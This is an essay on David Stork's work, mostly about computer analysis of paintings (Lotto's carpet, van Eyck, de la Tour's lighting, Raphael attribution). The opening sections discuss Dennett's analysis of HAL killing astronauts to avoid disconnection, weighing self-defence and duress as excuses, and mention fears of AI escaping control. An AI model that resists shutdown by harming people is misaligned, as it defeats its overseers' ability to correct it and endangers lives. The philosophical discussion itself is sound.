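Dennett's first test case is Deep Blue. He calls it an *intentional system*, meaning that people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He credits Deep Blue, not its programmers, with beating Kasparov in a game in 1996, because none of them found the winning moves. But he does not think this is enough for moral responsibility, which also requires *higher-order intentionality*: beliefs about one's own beliefs, desires about one's own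 desires, and so on. Deep Blue cannot examine or criticise its own way of playing, whereas HAL notices that a situation is new to it and complains that it cannot put certain suspicions about the mission out of its mind. When HAL tells Bowman that it wants to help, it might be sincere or lying, and Dennett holds that a being able to say this sincerely must also be able to say it insincerely.

A machine would need to know a good deal about human life to be a moral agent of this kind. Dennett thought that years of learning in a body were the only practical way to acquire this knowledge, and he bet on Cog, a humanoid robot then being built at MIT. But he added that if programmers somehow wrote an identical mind by hand, it would have the same moral standing.

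So HAL is a candidate for blame, but Dennett then looks for excuses that courts accept from people. HAL may have gone insane. In Clarke's novel, its orders create a conflict between telling the truth and concealing it, and the strain leads to mistakes. Its training may have amounted to brainwashing, if it left HAL unable to respond to reasons. Or HAL may have acted under duress, because the astronauts were about to disconnect it.

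The plea of duress depends on what disconnection would do to HAL. Dennett argues that Bowman commits assault, not murder, because he removes HAL's memory units without destroying them, which leaves HAL in a reversible coma. HAL might not have known that. If it expected something like death, self-defence might justify what it did, and some of the blame would pass to the trainers who never explained the difference. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it and that the mission mattered more than anything else. In that case, Dennett writes, it faced the same dilemma as a person in its place. He presents these arguments in HAL's defence but does not decide whether HAL is guilty.

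Self-defence is a much stronger argument for killing Poole, who was planning with Bowman to disconnect HAL, than for killing the three hibernating men, who had threatened nobody. A human defendant who killed sleeping colleagues because they might cause trouble later would have little chance of pleading self-defence successfully. Dennett does not discuss the three men separately.

### Stork on the dangers of AI

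In the long extracts that Rambus published, Stork's 2017 article for the anniversary of HAL's birth in the film is mostly about progress and hardly mentions danger. Stork complained that whenever computers master something, people decide that it was not real AI. He also praised AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a professional at the board game Go, for relying on patterns and structure where chess programs relied on massive search. This overstates the contrast, because AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves and used its networks to decide which were worth considering.

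A year later, the SETI Institute's *HAL's Legacy* (2018) advertised a talk in which Stork would explore the "potential deep dangers" of AI. In January 2020, he published his views in a one-page introduction to the reprint of Dennett's chapter. This introduction appears to be his fullest published statement on the subject.

Stork worried most there about jobs. He expected AI to automate away millions of them, in fields from food service to medical diagnosis, and thought it "dangerously overoptimistic" to trust the market to move retrained workers into new jobs. He mentioned warnings that AI might escape human control from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Sam Harris and "many other leading AI researchers", although Musk, Hawking and Harris were not AI researchers. He believed the most pressing dangers would come from people who deliberately misused AI. For quite some time, he wrote, the guilty mind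 that mattered would belong to "some power-hungry human villain" and not to a conscious and evil machine, "but who knows?" He also asked whether it would be ethical to disconnect a talking care robot from the bedside of a lonely old person, and left the question open, as he had in 1997.

HAL does not fit either of Stork's alternatives very well. Nobody in the story uses HAL to commit murder, and Clarke does not portray it as evil. Its makers gave it an important mission and conflicting orders, and it killed people who seemed to be in the way.

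## What can Stork's computer analysis establish about a painting?

Stork's work on paintings became widely known through a dispute with the painter David Hockney and the physicist Charles Falco. In 2000 Hockney proposed that, from about 1430 onward, some European painters had traced projected images. He had noticed what he thought was a photographic quality in portraits by the French painter Ingres, and then looked for it in earlier pictures. In the theory he developed with Falco, a painter lit the subject with sunlight, projected its image onto the panel or canvas with a lens or a concave mirror, traced the useful parts and did the rest by eye.

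No known document of the period describes a painter doing this. The earliest text that supports the possibility, by the Italian experimenter Giambattista della Porta, dates from 1558. Hockney and Falco therefore looked for evidence in the pictures, and Stork tested that evidence with computer vision.

### Lotto's carpet

Hockney and Falco's central example was Lorenzo Lotto's *Husband and Wife*, which shows a table covered with a patterned carpet. In *Optics at the Dawn of the Renaissance* (2003), they noted that an octagonal pattern on the carpet seems to go out of focus towards the back. A lens close to its subject keeps only a shallow zone sharp, here about 16 cm deep. To copy the whole pattern, Lotto would have had to refocus twice, slightly reducing the scale of the image each time. Hockney and Falco estimated from the width of the woman's shoulders that the front of the pattern was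 0.56 of life size. By fitting an octagon in three pieces, they got 0.48 for the middle and 0.42 for the back.

For a lens of focal length *f*, focused on something at distance *d*, the scale *M* is

M = f / (d − f), so 1/M = d/f − 1

Going 16 cm deeper therefore raises 1/M by 16/f. The first two scales give 1/0.48 − 1/0.56 ≈ 0.298, which implies a focal length of about 54 cm and a lens 150 cm from the carpet. Another 16 cm should then reduce the scale to 0.42, which matches the measurement. Only this third scale tests the refocusing explanation, because the first two were used to calculate the focal length. The effect is small. On the same figures, a lens that stayed in one place would give scales of 0.51 and 0.46 at the two greater depths, so the evidence for refocusing is a departure of 5 to 9 per cent from ordinary perspective.

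Stork argued in Diatrope's *Lorenzo Lotto, Husband and wife* that an irregular carpet could produce the same departures. Girls in Anatolia knotted these carpets by hand, and traders rolled them up and carried them to Venice. Most of those now in museums have irregularities as large as the supposed optical effects, and nobody can measure the carpet Lotto painted.

Stork and Dirk Robinson, a colleague at Ricoh, also used ray-tracing software to simulate the mirror version of the theory. A concave mirror sends light back towards the subject, so the canvas has to stand near the carpet without blocking the light. Lotto's canvas is 116 cm wide, so the light must strike the mirror at a large angle to get round it. The image is then about equally blurred at every depth, so Lotto would have had no reason to refocus. This is strong evidence against a mirror but not against a lens, which passes light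 through to a canvas on the far side. In the University of Arizona's *Scientific and Technical Questions* (2016), Falco describes how a student reproduced the pattern at the right scale with one lens from a pair of reading glasses.

Falco later photographed the painting in infrared, which makes the red and yellow paint largely transparent and leaves the black lines visible. He found firm lines at the front of the pattern, hesitant ones in the middle and short dashes at the back. The lines changed at the depths where he expected Lotto to have refocused. Stork had spent many hours studying the painting at the Hermitage and found no sign of tracing. The infrared lines are probably Falco's best evidence, though a painter working by eye might also take less trouble over the far end of a pattern. Falco's later calculation is less tidy than the one from 2003 because it allows for the depth of field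 to grow with distance, which leaves eight unknowns and seven equations. He therefore had to assume a distance between the lens and the carpet, and got a focal length of 63 ± 9 cm.

### Van Eyck's chandelier and cardinal

Hockney said on American television that the chandelier in Jan van Eyck's Arnolfini portrait (1434) was "in perfect perspective", as a traced one would be. In a photograph of a perfectly regular chandelier, lines through matching points on different arms meet at vanishing points on a single horizon. Stork drew such lines on the painting and they did not meet. In *Optics and the Old Masters* (2004), Falco replied that Stork had used decorative pieces attached by hand. Falco also photographed a modern chandelier whose arms were uneven by less than a centimetre, and its lines did not meet either. He and Hockney had instead used the candle holders and found that, after correcting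 for perspective, all six were within 1.5 per cent of a circle and within 7 degrees of the corners of a hexagon.

Falco's photograph shows that the line test can fail on a genuine projection. Criminisi and Stork (2004), in *Did the great masters use optical projections while painting?*, used a better test. Each arm of the chandelier is roughly flat, so if two arms have the same shape, a single geometrical transformation will map the image of one onto the image of the other. They aligned the arms in pairs, measured the mismatch, and compared it with that in photographs of similar real chandeliers. Criminisi (2004), in *Machine Vision*, concluded that the errors came from the painting, not the metalwork, and complained that Hockney and Falco had not explained how they corrected for perspective.

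Hockney and Falco must assume that the carpet was regular and the chandelier irregular, while Stork must assume the opposite. Nobody can now examine either object, but Stork's assumptions have better support, because most surviving carpets of the type are irregular and the old chandeliers that he and Criminisi measured were highly regular.

Poor perspective across a whole painting is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems. Criminisi pointed out that a painter who traced patch by patch would have moved the mirror between patches, and that even a slight turn moves the vanishing points a long way. The tracing theory therefore predicts accurate patches with jumps between them. *Did Early Renaissance Painters Trace Optically Projected Images?* reports that the vision scientist Christopher Tyler found the opposite in Lotto's carpet, with errors inside the patches and good agreement across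 the whole. Good perspective would not prove tracing either. The realist painter Nicholas Williams painted two complicated chandeliers by eye, and Stork judged their perspective far better than van Eyck's.

Stork could rule out one specific suggestion, that van Eyck might have turned round the convex mirror shown on the back wall and used it as a projector. The suggestion appeared in an introduction to the theory on WebExhibits, an online museum. In Diatrope's *Jan van Eyck, Portrait of Giovanni (?) Arnolfini and his wife*, Stork estimated the mirror's focal length at 18 cm and the focal length needed for the picture at about 68 cm. Stanford Magazine's *Masters of Deception* gives his figures as 12 cm and almost 60 cm. The estimates are evidently rough, but on either set of figures the mirror is much too strongly curved. Falco replied that the mirror could not have projected an image of itself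 anyway.

Van Eyck drew Cardinal Niccolò Albergati in silverpoint in 1431 and copied the drawing as a painting, about 40 per cent larger, in 1432. When enlarged, the drawing matches the painting closely, but some outlines, including the ear, match only after a shift. Hockney and Falco inferred that van Eyck had projected the drawing and bumped the projector partway through. In an early summary in *Art and Optics*, Stork thought van Eyck had more likely used a grid, which he said explained many features of the images "compellingly". Stork later considered other tools, including the reducing compass, which copies distances at a fixed ratio and dates from Roman times.

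Thomas Ketelsen and his team then found nine tiny pinpricks along the outlines of the drawing, like those the points of a reducing compass would leave. Falco answered that nobody can date the holes and that nine are too few for so close a copy. But Stork and Duarte (2007) had found that a talented realist artist could achieve comparable accuracy without a projector. Falco is right about the dating, but the holes are physical traces of a simple tool that existed at the time, and nobody has found such a trace of a projector. A good fit to the outlines proves little by itself, since Stork's grid had also seemed to fit them.

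Stork and colleagues say that independent scholars unanimously reject direct tracing for the years 1430 to 1550, but they claim only to have rebutted the evidence for it, not to have disproved it. This limited claim seems right. They left aside Hockney's weaker claim, that painters saw projections and imitated the look, because they could think of no satisfactory way to test it. Stork does not dismiss optical evidence in every period. *Did Tim paint a Vermeer?*, which he wrote with Tyler and the historian Sara Schechner, rejects one theory about Vermeer's use of a mirror but treats the small disc-shaped highlights in Vermeer's paintings as some of the most compelling "optical" evidence in them.

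### Where does the light come from?

Hockney also thought that Georges de la Tour had traced projections for *Christ in the Carpenter's Studio* (1645), a scene with a single candle. A candle is far too dim to light a scene for projection, so Hockney suggested that a much brighter light had stood in St Joseph's place while de la Tour painted Christ, and in Christ's place while he painted Joseph. To test this, Stork tried to locate the light source in the painting.

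Stork and Johnson, in *Computer Vision, Image Analysis, and Master Art*, adapted a method for detecting doctored photographs so that it works on pictures with few shadows and no record of the objects' shapes. The brightness of a matt surface depends on the angle at which light strikes it, but in a flat picture it is usually hard to tell which way a surface faces, except at its outline. At the edge of a rounded shin or cheek, the surface is just turning out of sight, so it faces sideways to the viewer, at right angles to the outline, and the software can determine that direction from the picture.

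For each point on the outline, the software measures the brightness just inside the edge and the outward direction **n**, an arrow of length 1. It then looks for the values that best fit

brightness = a + L · n

where *a* is the ambient light, which reaches every point equally, and **L** is an arrow towards the main light, longer when the light is stronger. The product L · n is largest where the surface faces the light.

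Suppose the brightness is 0.8 where the surface faces right, n = (1, 0), and 0.6 where it faces up, n = (0, 1). At a third point, n = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.88. The equations are:

a + Lₓ = 0.8

a + Lᵧ = 0.6

a + 0.6Lₓ + 0.8Lᵧ = 0.88

Substituting the first two into the third gives 0.96 − 0.4a = 0.88, so a = 0.2 and L = (0.6, 0.4). The light comes from the right, about 34 degrees above horizontal.

Three points always give an answer, even when the painter has made a mistake. If the third brightness were 0.80, the same calculation would give a = 0.4 and L = (0.4, 0.2), and the light would seem to come from 27 degrees. With more points, the software chooses the values that minimise the total squared error. A large remaining error suggests that something is wrong; for example, the surface may vary in colour or part of it may be in shadow. The method finds the light's direction only within the plane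 of the picture, because a surface at the outline has no tilt towards the viewer and its brightness cannot show how far the light is in front of the object or behind it.

The method assumes a distant light, whose direction is the same everywhere. A nearby candle lights different parts of a scene from different directions, and the directions estimated from several outlines should cross near the flame. Stork and Johnson found that the best single position for the light in de la Tour's painting was the candle. Cast shadows also supported this position, most clearly the shadow of Joseph's hand on the beam below. A three-dimensional computer model that Stork built with Yasuo Furuichi matched the painting better with the light at the candle than in Joseph's place. The brightness of the floor was weaker evidence for the candle, and a few shadows of tools beneath Joseph did not support it. Falco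 alleges on his website that one of Stork's papers on the painting relies on erroneous data.

Several methods using different parts of the picture give the same result, which is good evidence against Hockney's arrangement of lights. But the analysis can identify only the light that de la Tour depicted, which may not be the light in his studio. He may have painted from a real candle, or he may simply have known how candlelight falls.

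That difference matters more when a painter departs from optics. Wijntjes and de Ridder write in *Shading and shadowing on Canaletto's Piazza San Marco* that Canaletto mastered perspective in buildings but seems to have found it hard in shadows. In one painting he avoided the problem by making the sunlight run parallel to the picture. Software might recover that direction correctly, but inferring the time of day from it would be a mistake. One safeguard is to compare several parts of a picture. Johnson, Stork and colleagues (2008) did this for Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* in *Inferring Illumination Direction Estimated from Disparate Sources in Paintings*, estimating the light's direction from a cast shadow, the outline, and models of the pearl, the eyes and the face. If Vermeer had invented the light, these estimates would probably disagree.

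### Is it a Raphael?

Tests of perspective and light rest on known geometry, but a classifier trained on an artist's work does not, and its users may not know which features it relies on. In 2023 Hassan Ugail, Stork and colleagues trained one to recognise Raphael's work. They used 49 images of accepted Raphaels and 49 of works by other painters, including Rembrandt, Peter Lely and Anthony van Dyck. A neural network already trained on photographs turned each image into a list of features, and a simpler classifier learned to separate the two groups. The classifier sometimes accepted imitations, so they added a second test that compared a painting's edges, including those of brushstrokes, with the edges in Raphael's paintings.

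Ugail, Stork and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98 per cent, but the test was small and fairly easy. Forty of the Raphaels were used for training, which left nine for testing. The other painters included Rembrandt, Lely and van Dyck, who worked in the seventeenth century, about a hundred years after Raphael. Disputes about Raphael usually involve his pupils and imitators, whose work is much harder to tell from his. They acknowledged that the system's value depends on the choice of other painters and that they had not explored a wide range.

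Even if the 98 per cent accuracy figure is correct, many of the paintings the classifier accepts could be misattributed if few of those it tests are genuine. This follows from the Bayes rule in Stork's textbook. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 doubtful paintings are really by Raphael. The classifier would accept 49 of them, along with 19 of the other 950, so more than a quarter of the paintings it accepted would not be by Raphael.

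The study's classifier gave the *Madonna della Rosa*, in the Prado, a probability of only 0.57 of being by Raphael. When the researchers tested parts of the painting separately, Joseph's face scored low, while the other parts looked like Raphael's work. Some art historians had already suspected that Raphael's associate Giulio Romano worked on the painting. The result is a good reason to examine Joseph again, but it does not identify Giulio, since the classifier only distinguishes Raphael's work from work by anyone else. Later repainting, or a shortage of old bearded men among the training images, might also lower the score.

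### What computers add to expert judgement

Stork calls his approach computer-assisted connoisseurship, a term from the subtitle of his book *Pixels & Paintings*. Stanford University also lists two recent articles by him on the subject, "How AI is expanding art history" in *Nature* (2023) and a survey of computer vision and fine art in *Communications of the ACM* (2024). In the Raphael study, he and his co-authors treated the classifier as help with close looking, which is only one part of an attribution. Experts also need the record of past owners, the chemistry of the paint, and the work's subject and condition. Stork argued as early as 2010 that anyone using such methods needs deep knowledge of the painting, the artist's habits and the period.

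Art historians were wary of computer analysis of art. Spratt and Elgammal (2014), in *Computational Beauty*, surveyed computer scientists and art historians at five American universities. Most of the computer scientists thought AI in the humanities was the start of a change for the better, but most of the art historians did not. Both groups thought they should work together, and neither expected computers to take art historians' jobs.

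Later disputes give the art historians some reason for caution. In January 2023 Ugail and a colleague used a face-matching program to support the attribution of another painting, the de Brécy Tondo, to Raphael. That same year the Swiss company Art Recognition estimated an 85 per cent probability that Raphael had not painted it. In 2025 the company's software favoured Caravaggio as the painter of a *Lute Player* that Sotheby's and the Metropolitan Museum of Art had judged not to be by him. When programs contradict each other or the experts, nobody can tell from a percentage which is wrong. Someone still has to examine the painting and its history, as Stork recommends, though experts can be wrong too.

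Walton and Harth (2026), in *Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent*, object that classifiers give probabilities without tracing them to anything visible in the work. Their system describes a painting's style in words. It breaks the image into a mixture of 1,000 recurring visual features, and a language model labels each feature from curators' writing about the paintings that show it most strongly. At least three quarters of the sentences in a description must cite these features, so a reader can check those sentences against the picture.

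For Picasso's *The Blue Room*, painted in 1901, the closest match in the collection was a work from about 1918 by André Lhote, a member of Picasso's circle. This may be a useful artistic connection, as Walton and Harth believe, but as an attribution it would name the wrong painter and a date about 17 years too late. The labels also come from texts about similar paintings, so a fluent description may not capture what the network responded to. Like Stork, Walton and Harth leave attribution to art historians and use the system to suggest what the historians might investigate.
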